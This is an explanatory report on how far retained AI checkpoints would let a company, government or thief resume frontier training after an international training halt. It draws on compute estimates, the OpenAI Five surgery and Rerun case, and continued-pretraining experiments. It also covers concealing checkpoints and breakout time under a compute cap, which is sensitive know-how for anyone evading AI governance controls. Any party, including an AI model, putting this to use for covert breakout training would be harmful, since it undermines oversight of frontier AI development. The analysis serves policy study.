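# Retained AI checkpoints as starting points for new frontier training

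## What a checkpoint contains and why it matters in a training halt

A checkpoint is a saved state of an AI model in training. It always includes the model's weights, the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts and that determine what the model does. Developers routinely save checkpoints because a run that uses hundreds or thousands of chips for weeks will occasionally crash and need a saved state to resume from.

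The same files would matter in a different way if governments halted the training of frontier models, the most capable models of their day. Unless its terms went further, a halt would stop new training runs but leave the files from earlier runs on disk. If a company or state kept its models through the halt and later tried to build a more capable one, with or without permission, would it have to start from scratch?

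A new training run can start from a retained checkpoint instead of from scratch. This can save nearly all of the computation or only a few percent, depending mostly on how far the new model is meant to surpass the old one. Saving computation does not necessarily save time or engineers' work.

### The stages of training and their cost

Pretraining comes first and usually takes most of the computation. The model learns to predict large amounts of text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The result, called a base model, can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, a reasoner or an agent through fine-tuning on worked examples and reinforcement learning on scored tasks.

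*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports how much data went into each stage of training a model with 32 billion parameters, or weights, at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory that publishes its data and code along with its models. Pretraining used 5.5 trillion tokens. The next stage, "midtraining", consisted of two parallel runs, each on 100 billion tokens of selected mathematics, code and question-answering data, and the team merged the results. The merged model was then trained on another 100 billion tokens weighted towards long documents before post-training began. Each stage after pretraining started from the checkpoint left by the previous one, so starting a new run from old weights is ordinary practice within a single project, though a halt would lengthen the time between saving a checkpoint and training from it.

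Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. For language models they mostly estimate it with a short rule:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

*ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of predicting training results, explains where the six comes from. Passing one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, takes about four. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) traces the formula to papers by Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022). It also gives the term that the formula omits, which grows with the length of text the model reads at once, so the formula is an approximation.

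The word "active" matters because many large models are now mixtures of experts, in which most of the weights sit in parallel sub-networks and each token passes through only a few of them. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes such a model, with 400 billion parameters in total, 13 billion active per token and 17 trillion tokens of pretraining. The rule gives about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total parameter count instead would make the estimate thirty times too high. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, also counts only the active experts on its methods page, *Estimation*. For Olmo 3, whose 32 billion parameters are all active, the estimate is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, close to Trinity Large's even though Olmo 3 has less than a tenth of the weights.

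### What the files hold

*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) itemizes a full checkpoint of a mixture-of-experts model with 166.7 billion parameters. The weights take up 621 GiB at 32-bit precision. The optimizer state takes up twice as much because Adam, the training algorithm, keeps two running averages for every weight. One is an average of the weight's recent gradients, which indicate which way and how strongly the weight should move, and the other is an average of their squares. Adam uses both to size the next step. Everything else the run needs to continue, such as the step count, the position in the training data and the state of the random-number generator, fits into a few hundredths of a GiB.

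The checkpoint totals 1,863 GiB, or about two terabytes, which fits on one or two drives. Hiding it doesn't require the building or the large supply of electricity that a hidden data center needs.

The weights alone, at the 16-bit precision developers usually publish, would be a sixth of that. *LLMTailor* (2026), which presents a tool for making checkpoints smaller, puts a full checkpoint at seven or more times the size of the 16-bit weights. The two figures are consistent because Olmo-core leaves out the 16-bit copy and rebuilds it after loading.

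If a checkpoint holds the full training state along with the weights, a run can resume as if it had never stopped. *LoopTitan* (2026), which describes a set of experimental language models, tested this by training for four steps, stopping, and resuming for four more. Every weight and optimizer value exactly matched those from eight uninterrupted steps. *LLMTailor* warns of large spikes or noisy updates when training resumes without the optimizer state.

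The damage from losing the optimizer state seems to fade over a longer run. *Reuse, Don't Retrain* (Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues, 2024) continued the training of a 15-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, already trained on 8 trillion tokens, and found a negligible difference in accuracy between loading the old optimizer state and starting with a fresh one. This result comes from a single model, but it is the more relevant one for a party coming out of a halt, which would want to train on for hundreds of billions of tokens and would have little use for an exact continuation of step 10,000.

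The owner of a checkpoint also does not need the original machines to resume training. Tao and colleagues label each saved piece by its place in the whole model so that a run can resume on a different number or arrangement of chips, though they report no measured restart of this kind. Changing the number of experts, the width or the layers takes more than reloading the checkpoint, and they call this a model conversion.

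### Four kinds of checkpoint, and who has them

The American company Arcee AI published three checkpoints from different stages of its Trinity Large training run. *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* is the model after 10 trillion tokens, before the company lowered the learning rate (the size of the steps in which training changes the weights). *Trinity-Large-Base* is the model after all 17 trillion tokens, with the learning rate lowered and the context extended. The third checkpoint is a lightly post-trained chat model.

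| Kind of checkpoint | What its owner can do with it | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Full mid-run state, with optimizer state and data position | Continue the same run exactly | The developer only |
| Base model saved before the learning rate was lowered | Continue pretraining with little adjustment | The developer; rarely published |
| Finished base model | Post-train it at once; for much more pretraining, usually raise the learning rate again | The developer; often published for open-weight models |
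| Post-trained model only | Use it, fine-tune it, or learn from its outputs; further pretraining may undo some of the post-training | Anyone, where the weights are open |

Many developers publish base models, and a few publish much more. Ettinger and colleagues released all their intermediate checkpoints, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies checkpoints from every major stage of a 16-billion-parameter model. VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, therefore overstated the case when it wrote that nearly every other open release arrives after instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. Arcee AI makes the narrower and more plausible claim that most published base models have already been through a lowering of the learning rate, some instruction data or early alignment work. Some developers don't release even a base model of that kind. Ettinger and colleagues note that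 there is none for Qwen 3 32B, a close competitor from the Chinese company Alibaba.

The companies that develop the strongest models sell access to them and don't publish the weights, so all four kinds stay inside those companies. The parties best placed to continue training from a frontier checkpoint after a halt are therefore the company that made it, a government that takes over the company's files, and anyone who steals the checkpoint.

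### Adviser and starting point

Even without further training, a retained model can help its owner by advising the people who build its successor. Tao and colleagues used AI tools to write parts of their training software and to manage experiments, and a party with a frontier model would rely on it more. A halt on training does not by itself prevent this. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede that their draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, concentrates on training, and that controls on the use of existing models would have to be more invasive. Such advice reduces engineering work and may turn up more efficient methods, but it does not supply the successor's weights.

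A retained model can supply the starting weights for a new training run, so it is a training state as well as a tool. The simplest method is continued pretraining, in which the owner loads the old weights and trains them on more text. The owner can also change the model's size or design first. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model that its developers grew in stages from a trained 2-billion-parameter one. Tao and colleagues decided against a related conversion, from an ordinary model to a mixture of experts, because the early advantage did not last through a longer run in a previously published study.

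Two other routes require only that the retained model can run, and neither copies its weights into the new model. In distillation, the new model (the student) trains on the outputs of the old one (the teacher). The old model can also write, rewrite or select training data for the new one. A party that has only a post-trained model is badly placed to resume its pretraining, but it can still use the model in both of these ways.

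### How much compute a checkpoint saves

Let C_s be the compute that a party needs to reach some target from scratch, and C_k the further compute that it needs to reach the same target from the checkpoint. Then

saving = 1 − C_k / C_s

If the target takes 10^26 FLOP from scratch and 4 × 10^25 from the checkpoint, the saving is 60 percent. The formula doesn't depend on how the checkpoint helps, so it applies to every route, as long as C_k includes the compute for running the teacher or generating the data. But developers rarely train the same large model both from scratch and from a checkpoint, so one of the two numbers is usually missing.

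A rougher estimate needs only the inherited compute, C_0, which is the FLOP already spent on the weights from which the new run starts. If further training simply adds to the old, C_k can be no smaller than C_s − C_0, and

saving ≤ C_0 / C_s

with a ceiling of 100 percent. For someone who takes Trinity Large at 10 trillion tokens and wants it at 17 trillion, the bound is 10/17, or 59 percent. Here it should be nearly exact, since the remaining 7 trillion tokens are just the rest of the same run.

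A frontier checkpoint trained with 10^26 FLOP covers all the compute for a target that needs 10^26 FLOP. It covers at most a tenth of a target that needs 10^27, leaving at least 9 × 10^26 FLOP of training to do, and at most a hundredth of one that needs 10^28. A retained checkpoint is therefore most useful to a party that wants to get back to where it was, or slightly past it.

An operation in the old run was not worth exactly as much as an operation in the new one, though the reasoning above assumes it was. Parmar and colleagues trained their model on another 300 billion tokens in several data mixtures, using the same compute each time. Average accuracy rose from 48.9 percent to 51.5 percent with the original data and to 55.4 percent with a better mixture.

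Several things could make the true saving smaller than the bound. A larger target usually calls for a larger model, and the old weights do not fit a larger model without conversion. Restarting could also reduce the saving. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), an account of a small speech-recognition project, warns that two jobs of 20,000 steps are generally not equivalent to one of 40,000, because the restart may rebuild the optimizer, schedule or data position differently.

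Checkpoints also lose value as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After two years at that rate, a 10^26 FLOP checkpoint is equivalent to about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP of training with current methods. For a target that needs 10^26 FLOP with those methods, the bound then drops from 100 percent to 11 percent. A halt that also stopped research would stop this loss, so the more effective the research ban, the longer retained checkpoints would keep their value.

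Simple subtraction can also underestimate the saving. The remaining run may need fewer FLOP if the kept model writes good data or teaches the new model, as well as supplying its starting weights. Some checkpoints also reflect more compute than their own training used, such as a small student that learned from a much larger teacher. In such cases the saving can exceed C_0 / C_s.

### From saved compute to saved time

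A compute cap forbids training runs above a set number of FLOP. Scher and colleagues set theirs at 10^24, slightly less than the compute used to pretrain Olmo 3 or Trinity Large. A breakout is one party's attempt to build forbidden AI before the others can stop it, and breakout time is how long that attempt takes to reach the forbidden capability. Scher and colleagues consider the concern that their plan leaves breakout time too short because it allows AI chips to remain in existence. They write that if the world decommissioned the chips and their supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. A retained checkpoint also shortens breakout time, because it reduces the amount of computation the chips have to do.

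One H100-equivalent, the capacity of a single NVIDIA H100 chip, is about 990 trillion operations a second at peak, and Epoch AI puts typical utilization in large runs at 30 to 50 percent. At 40 percent, 100,000 such chips would perform 10^26 FLOP in 29 days and 10^27 FLOP in 292 days. Starting from a 10^26 FLOP checkpoint would therefore save at most 29 days of the larger run, or 15 days with twice the chips. A party in a hurry would look for more chips anyway, since Epoch AI judges training runs longer than about nine months uneconomic even in normal times.

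The compute of the final run is only one of the things a party might save. A whole project uses far more compute, including for experiments, data generation and models that are never released. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs made up about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. Whether a party has to repeat the experiments depends on the code, records and people it has kept, and the weights are a poor substitute for those. A party with a checkpoint would also still have engineering work to do. Arcee AI warns that even fine-tuning its 10-trillion-token checkpoint takes substantial compute and expertise.

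Calendar time does not closely track any of these. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days from the start of training to its evaluation, on 1,024 H100 chips. Pretraining, midtraining and the long-document stage took about 47 of those days, which a party that already had the finished base model would have skipped. The other nine went to post-training, where the team ran each stage several times to find workable settings and lost at least a day of reinforcement learning to instability. After the release, the team continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips to get a stronger model. Already having the base model would not have shortened that extra run.

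## OpenAI Five: ten months of resumed training and a restart from scratch

Developers rarely train the same system both from old weights and from scratch, but OpenAI came close in 2019 with OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2. OpenAI kept training a single set of weights for ten months while it changed the network, the code and the game. It then trained a second system from scratch with the finished design. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes both runs.

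### A design that kept changing

Dota 2 is a game for two teams of five, each trying to destroy a building in the other's base. A match lasts about 45 minutes, in which OpenAI Five made about 20,000 decisions. The system learned by reinforcement learning. It played games and received rewards for winning and for useful steps such as collecting resources, and training adjusted its weights to favour actions that had earned more reward. It used no records of human games. It played 80 percent of its games against its current version and the rest against earlier versions.

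The design changed for three reasons. The team found better ways to train. It was also gradually adding features left out of the simplified game it had started with. And Valve, the game's publisher, kept releasing new versions, which the team had to adopt because human professionals played on them. Any of these changes could alter the number of inputs, the meaning of an input or the size of a layer, so that the old weights no longer fitted.

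The usual response to a change is to restart training. OpenAI (2018) described training each major revision from scratch as its normal development cycle. But training to a high level of skill took months, and a change came about every two weeks. The team moved to a new version of the game eight days before its match against the world champions, which left too little time to train a new model from scratch.

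### Surgery, step by step

The team called its alternative "surgery". It edited the saved weights so that they fitted the new network and so that the new network behaved as the old one had. In the simplest case, where the inputs and the available actions stay the same, the requirement is

new policy(o) = old policy(o), for every observation o

A policy here is the function that turns the agent's observations into probabilities for its possible actions. Berner and colleagues group this case with the methods of *Net2Net* (2015), which enlarge a trained network without changing the function it computes.

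A toy network shows the trick. It has one input x, two units in its middle layer and one output z, and it leaves out the nonlinear functions of a real network:

y₁ = 3x, y₂ = x − 1, z = 0.5y₁ + 2y₂

For x = 2 the units give 6 and 1, so z = 3 + 2 = 5. Now add a third unit with arbitrary incoming weights, say y₃ = 0.7x + 0.1, and an outgoing weight of zero:

z = 0.5y₁ + 2y₂ + 0 × y₃

The new unit outputs 1.5, but z is still 5, and z is unchanged for every other x too. With a random outgoing weight of, say, 2, z would have jumped to 8. In a large network, this kind of noise makes the agent play badly and causes large gradients that destroy what it has learned.

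The first training step can move the outgoing weight away from zero, because the weight's gradient is proportional to the unit's output, here 1.5. This is why the incoming weights should be random. If they were also zero, the unit would output zero, neither the incoming nor the outgoing weights would receive a gradient, and the unit would never learn. Two new units with identical incoming weights would receive identical updates and never learn to compute different things.

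The team handled new inputs the same way. When it let the agent observe the time until certain neutral creatures appeared, it set the weights on those inputs to zero, so they had no effect until training changed the weights.

Other changes made an exact match impossible. In August 2018 the team doubled the network's memory layer from 2,048 units to 4,096, increasing the model from 44 million parameters to 157 million. This layer feeds its output back into itself at the next step, so setting the new weights to zero would have left the new units identical to one another, and large random weights would have disrupted the old units. The team used small random weights, as large as possible without a noticeable drop in skill.

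When the team gave the agent control of "buyback", which revives a dead hero for a price, the agent misused it at first and began adapting its whole strategy to games full of bad buybacks. After that, the team introduced such changes gradually, raising the share of training games that included them from 0 to 100 percent and lowering it if skill fell. The team also set the learning rate to zero for several hours after each surgery, to give Adam's running averages time to adjust to the new network.

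All this took engineering work that a restart would have avoided, and many attempts failed. Deciding which weights to carry over was laborious until Raiman, Zhang and Dennison (2019) automated it in *Neural Network Surgery with Sets* by tracing which inputs interact with which weights. In a test that added 12 inputs per hero, their method transferred 98.68 percent of the parameters, and the faster version took 38 seconds.

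The team could rarely remove anything, though. The network kept receiving obsolete inputs, fixed at constant values, and one leftover measurably hurt its play. When a team member set 128 of the leftover's parameters to zero, the agent won about 55 percent of games against the unaltered version.

### Ten months instead of forty

OpenAI Five lost both its games at The International, Dota 2's annual championship, in August 2018. OpenAI wrote the following April that, by the time of those losses, a single model was already using the vast majority of the project's compute, so the only way to use more was to train for longer. OpenAI continued training from the same weights. On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, two games to none. OpenAI attributed the turnaround to eight times more training compute.

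A month later the team began the second run, which it called Rerun, with the final code, network and game version.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | June 30, 2018 to April 22, 2019 | May 18 to July 12, 2019 |
| Start | Random weights, then more than twenty surgeries | Random weights, no surgery |
| Training compute, in petaflop/s-days | 770 ± 50 by the OG match | 150 ± 5 |
| The same in FLOP | about 6.7 × 10^22 | about 1.3 × 10^22 |
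| GPUs computing weight updates | 480 to 1,536 | 512 |
| Result | Beat the world champions | Won over 98 percent of games against the final OpenAI Five |

A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for one day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. (In one place Berner and colleagues have Rerun ending on June 12, but they also put its length at two months, which fits the July date.)

"Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning" uses Rerun, the two-month restart from scratch, to estimate how much time was saved by surgery, the method of carrying a trained model over to a changed design. Twenty such restarts would have taken 40 months, while the project took ten. The paper calls this comparison naive and adds that in practice the team would have made fewer changes. Another reason to treat 40 months as high is that an early restart would only have had to regain the skill reached by then, and Rerun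 improved quickly at first. It reached a rating of 210 after 13 days but needed 42 to reach 258, on a scale where a lead of 8.3 points corresponds to winning about 80 percent of games. However, an early restart would also have used a worse design than Rerun's and so would have learned more slowly.

The ten-month run used about as much compute as five Reruns, so surgery saved compute if the team would otherwise have restarted more than about five times, using as much compute as Rerun each time. Twenty such restarts would have used 3,000 petaflop/s-days, so surgery would have saved 74 percent. With only ten restarts, the saving would still have been about half.

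Surgery also meant that the team always had a strong agent to experiment on. Some features of Dota 2 matter only in skilled play, so the team could not have tested them on a weak agent.

### Why the restart won

Rerun surpassed OpenAI Five with a fifth of the compute and was still improving when the team stopped training it. Berner and colleagues write that OpenAI Five had plateaued at a lower level of skill.

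This case suggests that inherited compute may be a poor guide to how much compute a checkpoint saves. OpenAI Five's weights had taken 770 petaflop/s-days to train, five times what Rerun needed from scratch. By the simple bound, C_0 / C_s, the weights could have saved all the compute needed to reach Rerun's level. But if the old agent really had stopped improving, more training of the same kind would never have reached that level, and the weights would have saved nothing.

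Berner and colleagues do not explain the plateau. One possible explanation is loss of plasticity, in which a network that has trained for a long time becomes worse at learning new things. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) found that agents tend to overfit their early experience, and that periodically resetting part of the network improved performance on Atari games and simulated control tasks. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), more recent work favors measurable explanations, such as units that stop responding and weights that grow too large. The problem also occurs outside games. *FIRE* (2026) cites several studies in which models trained in increments generalized worse than models trained from scratch.

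It is unclear whether OpenAI Five lost plasticity. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that plasticity loss is smaller when the environment changes gradually, and OpenAI phased in its changes where it could. The team had also experimented with learning rates and other settings during the original run, sometimes in a hurry before a match, whereas Rerun changed only four settings on a simple schedule. Nobody ran an experiment to separate the effects of these setting changes from those of plasticity loss.

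Starting from old weights can also save training. In *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) continued training an Atari agent with a different optimizer after its first 200 million frames of play. After 20 million more frames, it matched an agent trained from scratch with that optimizer on 400 million. They also used an old agent to start a new one with a different network and learning algorithm, which surgery cannot do. The new agent stayed ahead of an identical agent trained from scratch throughout, and needed 50 million frames to nearly match the score the other reached at 100 million. These agents are far smaller than OpenAI Five and had much shorter training histories, but the comparisons are cleaner.

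### Keeping the weights and keeping the recipe

Rerun used none of OpenAI Five's weights, but it relied on the first run's network design, training code, choice of inputs and rewards, and schedule of settings, as well as the knowledge of what had failed. Berner and colleagues say they could not have trained Rerun at the outset, because they learned how to do it during the ten-month run.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, count Rerun as a fivefold gain in efficiency within two months. They caution that some of the first run's extra compute was due to the changing game, though it is hard to say how much, so the recipe alone accounts for less than the full factor of five. The first run's 770 petaflop/s-days also leave out the small studies and false starts behind the recipe, and so understate the compute needed to develop it. For both runs,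 the compute figures cover only the updating of weights, which made up roughly 30 percent of the ten-month run's cost in dollars. Most of the rest was spent on playing the games.

The rerun also showed that the order in which the team had added things during the first run mattered, and the final code did not record that order. One example was Divine Rapier, a powerful item that heroes drop when they die and enemies can pick up. The team had introduced it late in the first run, and it caused no trouble. When a fresh agent had it from the start, the agent's skill fell as it began to use the item, and skill kept rising once the team banned it. Berner and colleagues suspect that the first agent coped because it had already learned to play for the team's reward rather than each hero's own.

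While a design is still changing, kept weights spare a party coming out of a halt from restarting training after each change. Once the design has settled, the training recipe may be more useful than the weights, and deleting the weights does not delete the recipe. A thief who had only OpenAI Five's weights would have had a champion player but little idea how to train a better one. However, the same team trained Rerun only weeks after the first run ended, so it is weak evidence about what strangers could do from a written description, or what the same people could do ten years later.

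### How far this applies to language models

OpenAI Five generated its own training data by playing the game. This data became outdated within minutes. In small experiments, training on games from about eight versions earlier slowed learning significantly. A restart therefore needed the game software but no stored data set. Training a language model, by contrast, depends heavily on trillions of tokens of selected text. A party that had lost this text could not repeat the original run, but it could still train the old weights on other text. Predicting text is also a more stable task than playing a game whose rules change, so less of what a language model has learned should become obsolete.

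Restarting took OpenAI little compute partly because the whole run was small. OpenAI Five had 159 million parameters, while the model in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* has 400 billion, and training Rerun took about a hundredth of the compute used to pretrain that model. If a settled recipe cut the compute for a 10^26 FLOP model to a fifth, as it did for Rerun, the restart would still need 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twenty times the cap that Scher and colleagues propose.

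The closest parallel among language models is a run by Marin, an open AI laboratory. Its 32-billion-parameter model became unstable after 2.7 trillion tokens, and neither rebuilding the optimizer state nor changing the optimizer fixed this. Rather than start over, the team added a normalization step to the network's attention layers and loaded the old weights into the new design. The change disturbed the model's predictions, so it was not surgery in OpenAI's strict sense. Training loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), and the instability disappeared. The team trained the model to 6.4 trillion tokens in total but never trained a second model from scratch with the corrected design, so it is unknown whether a restart would have produced a better model, as it did at OpenAI.

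## Continued pretraining in controlled experiments

In 2023 and 2024, researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, trained language models both from old weights and from scratch, though at a smaller scale than Marin. The models that started from old weights nearly matched those trained from scratch, using about half the compute. To achieve this, the researchers had to deal with the low learning rate at which a finished run ends and the tendency of new data to overwrite what a model learned from the old data.

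### Where the first run leaves the learning rate

Most pretraining runs of that period followed a cosine schedule. The learning rate climbs to its maximum over the first percent or so of the run, then falls along half a cosine wave:

learning rate = min + ½ × (max − min) × (1 + cos(πp))

Here p is the fraction of the decline completed, from 0 to 1. In the Mila experiments, the learning rate typically fell from 3 × 10^-4 to 3 × 10^-5, passing 1.65 × 10^-4 halfway. The model learns quickly while the steps are large, then settles as they shrink, which lowers its loss. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not trained on.

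Anyone who resumes from the finished model has to choose a learning rate. At the old minimum, the model adapts slowly to new text. Raising the rate again, or "re-warming" it, disturbs weights that had settled. Gupta, Thérien and colleagues (2023) isolated this disturbance in *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* by further training a 410-million-parameter model on text from the same source. The model had already trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text, and they trained it on another 50 billion. Although the data had not changed, the loss rose with the learning rate, and the model did not regain its earlier performance.

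New data does further damage, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, because the updates that fit the weights to new text also change weights that the model needs for the old text. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues, 2024) measured the effects of re-warming and new data at the same re-warmed learning rate. Loss on the Pile rose by at most 0.1 when the model kept training on the Pile, and by 0.35 when it moved to SlimPajama, a newer English data set. Re-warming alone therefore seems to account for less than a third of the initial damage.

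### Raise the rate, lower it again, replay old text

As a remedy, the owner raises the learning rate to roughly its old maximum, lowers it again over the course of the new run, and mixes some of the old data into the new.

Gupta and colleagues tried the first two steps without the third when they continued training their model on SlimPajama. Every re-warmed model ended with a lower loss on SlimPajama than a model of the same size trained from scratch on it alone. Raising the maximum learning rate lowered the loss on the new data but increased it on the old. The length of the warm-up hardly mattered, and skipping it caused only a brief spike in the loss. A model kept at a constant learning rate did best for the first 100 billion tokens, but by 200 billion it had fallen behind even the model trained from scratch.

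Ibrahim and colleagues added the third step, which they call replay. They kept the total number of tokens fixed, so a run of 300 billion tokens with 5 percent replay contains 285 billion new tokens and 15 billion old ones. In their hardest test, they took a 405-million-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile and continued training it on 200 billion tokens of German web text. Its loss on the Pile before the switch was 2.17.

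| Share of old data in the new run | Final loss on the Pile | Final loss on German | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.56 | 1.11 | 2.34 |
| 1% | 2.83 | 1.12 | 1.97 |
| 5% | 2.57 | 1.12 | 1.85 |
| 10% | 2.46 | 1.13 | 1.80 |
| 25% | 2.33 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 2.24 | 1.22 | 1.73 |
| Retrained from scratch on both data sets | 2.26 | 1.25 | 1.75 |

Mixing in one percent old data halved forgetting and barely reduced performance in German. With 25 percent, the resumed model matched the retrained one on average. With 50 percent, it did slightly better than the retrained one in both languages, even though it had seen 100 billion fewer German tokens.

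The move from the Pile to SlimPajama needed less replay because the two data sets overlap. The small model's loss on the Pile rose by 0.27 without replay and by 0.06 with 5 percent replay. The researchers then repeated this milder test with a model of about 10 billion parameters. With 5 percent replay, the resumed model had an average loss of 1.89 on the two data sets, compared with 1.87 for a model retrained on both. Its average score on 13 benchmarks was 47.7, compared with 48.0 for the retrained model.

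The gap was much larger on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The resumed model scored 28.8 percent, little better than the 25 percent expected from guessing, while the retrained model scored 37.8 percent. On the other twelve benchmarks, the resumed model was slightly ahead on average. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the MMLU gap is due to the small amount of training data, and they point to a later project that used their techniques and improved its model's MMLU score during continued pretraining. They ran each configuration only once, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

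### What continuing saved

For a model of fixed size, training compute is proportional to the number of tokens. A party that already had the Pile model would have saved

English to English: 1 − 300/600 = 50 percent

English to German: 1 − 200/500 = 60 percent

Resuming training of the 10-billion-parameter model takes about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, compared with 3.5 × 10^22 for training from scratch. In the English case, the effective saving is a little under half, because the resumed model ended slightly behind the one trained from scratch.

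These percentages are the inherited share of total compute, which depends on the data set sizes the researchers chose. The small performance gap between the resumed and retrained models is more informative, because it means that nearly all the inherited compute contributed to the final result.

A party without enough compute to retrain on everything might instead spend the same 300 billion tokens training a fresh model on only the newer data. At 10 billion parameters, that fresh model averaged 45.4 on the benchmarks, 2.3 points below the resumed model with replay. The old weights were therefore useful even to a party that lacked the compute for full retraining.

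All these models used the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), and each comparison used a single model design. The experiments therefore do not test the better methods that developers could use for a restarted model after a long halt.

### A model that had already seen 8 trillion tokens

The Mila models had trained on little text by commercial standards, whereas the 15-billion-parameter NVIDIA model that Parmar and colleagues continued training had already seen 8 trillion tokens. They tried three schedules that re-warmed the learning rate, and all gave lower accuracy than a schedule that started at 4.5 × 10^-5, the rate at which the first run had ended, and decayed to a hundredth of that.

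The NVIDIA results probably differ from the Mila results because of how much the model still had to learn. The NVIDIA continuation used 300 billion tokens, less than 4 percent of the original run, and almost all its text came from sources the model had already trained on. The model therefore had little need for large updates and little time to recover from them. Gupta's constant-rate model led early in training, which fits this explanation. An owner who wants a modest improvement can probably leave the learning rate low, while one who plans to train on as much new text as old will have to raise it.

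Most of NVIDIA's gain came from a better data mixture, which the team introduced in two stages. For the first part of the run, it gave more weight to high-quality sources. Once the learning rate had dropped to a fifth of its starting value, the team switched to a mixture that included question-and-answer examples and more text on the model's weak subjects. Average accuracy on four benchmarks reached 56.1 percent, compared with 51.5 percent on the original mixture. This gain of 4.6 percentage points is the paper's headline 9 percent improvement, expressed in absolute terms. The timing of the switch also mattered, since accuracy was only 52.8 percent when the team used the second mixture from the start.

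Longer runs brought diminishing returns. Accuracy was 55.0 percent after 100 billion tokens, 56.1 after 300 billion and 56.8 after a trillion. The team suspects that the model was seeing the same documents too often. When the team replaced the ordinary text in the second mixture with documents resembling the question-and-answer examples, the trillion-token run reached 57.9 percent.

Parmar and colleagues did not retrain the model from scratch, so their results don't measure how much compute continued pretraining saves. Training on all 8.3 trillion tokens again would have taken about 28 times as much compute as the continuation, so the saving would be 96 percent if the retrained model were no better. But it might well have been better, since it could have used the improved mixture throughout training.

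### Putting a value on old compute

Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training*, suggest a way to express a checkpoint's earlier training in terms of the new data. They train small models from scratch on the new text and fit a curve that relates loss L to compute C:

L(C) = L₀ + α × C^(−γ)

L₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and α and γ are fitted constants. The researchers then measure the checkpoint's loss on the new text, L_init, and solve for the compute that would have produced the same loss from scratch:

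equivalent compute = (α / (L_init − L₀))^(1/γ)

For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 6 trillion tokens, the answer is 7.0 × 10^20 FLOP. By the usual rule, its actual training took about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, some 400 times as much.

A fresh model trained with a quarter of one percent of this checkpoint's original compute would not necessarily replace it. The curve behind that figure comes from models with 100 million and 500 million parameters and covers loss on one mixture of text, so a fresh model that matched the checkpoint there could still lack much of what the checkpoint had learned elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues use the figure only to choose a learning rate and a batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each update). Using it instead of the raw compute raised the average score only slightly, from 51.1 to 51.3, after continued pretraining of the 8-billion-parameter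 model. Still, the gap between the two compute figures is a reason not to assume that compute spent on one kind of text counts fully towards another.

The method also reduces the compute needed for trials before a resumed run. Nine trial runs with the 8-billion-parameter model would have taken 1.02 × 10^22 FLOP, about five times as much as the continuation. Trials with small models took 8.15 × 10^20 FLOP.

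### Saving the model before the final decay

Re-warming is necessary because the first run lowered its learning rate. A developer who expects to continue training can avoid much of the trouble by keeping the rate constant for most of the run. In what Ibrahim and colleagues call an infinite schedule, the rate rises, falls to a moderate level and stays there for as long as new data arrives. The developer lowers it quickly to its minimum only when they want a finished model. They save a checkpoint just before that drop and later resume training from it.

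In a test of a 405-million-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens, two such schedules reached about the same final loss as a cosine schedule. The team then split the data into three batches of 100 billion tokens and saw negligible forgetting from one batch to the next. All three batches came from SlimPajama, so the test did not include a change in the kind of text. DeepSeek has since used an undecayed checkpoint to build a coding model at a much larger scale.

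Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, did test a change of data, moving models of up to 1.7 billion parameters from general web text to a more specialized collection. They found that they could predict the loss at any step as the sum of two parts. The first is the loss the model would have had if training had continued on the old data. The second is a shift caused by the new data:

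shift = B × (1 − (1 + E × S)^(−β))

S is the sum of the learning rates over all steps since the switch, and B, E and β are fitted constants. The shift starts at zero, grows fastest just after the switch and levels off towards B, which is positive for old text and negative for new text. Replay made the shift smaller, but the starting checkpoint and the model's size did not affect it.

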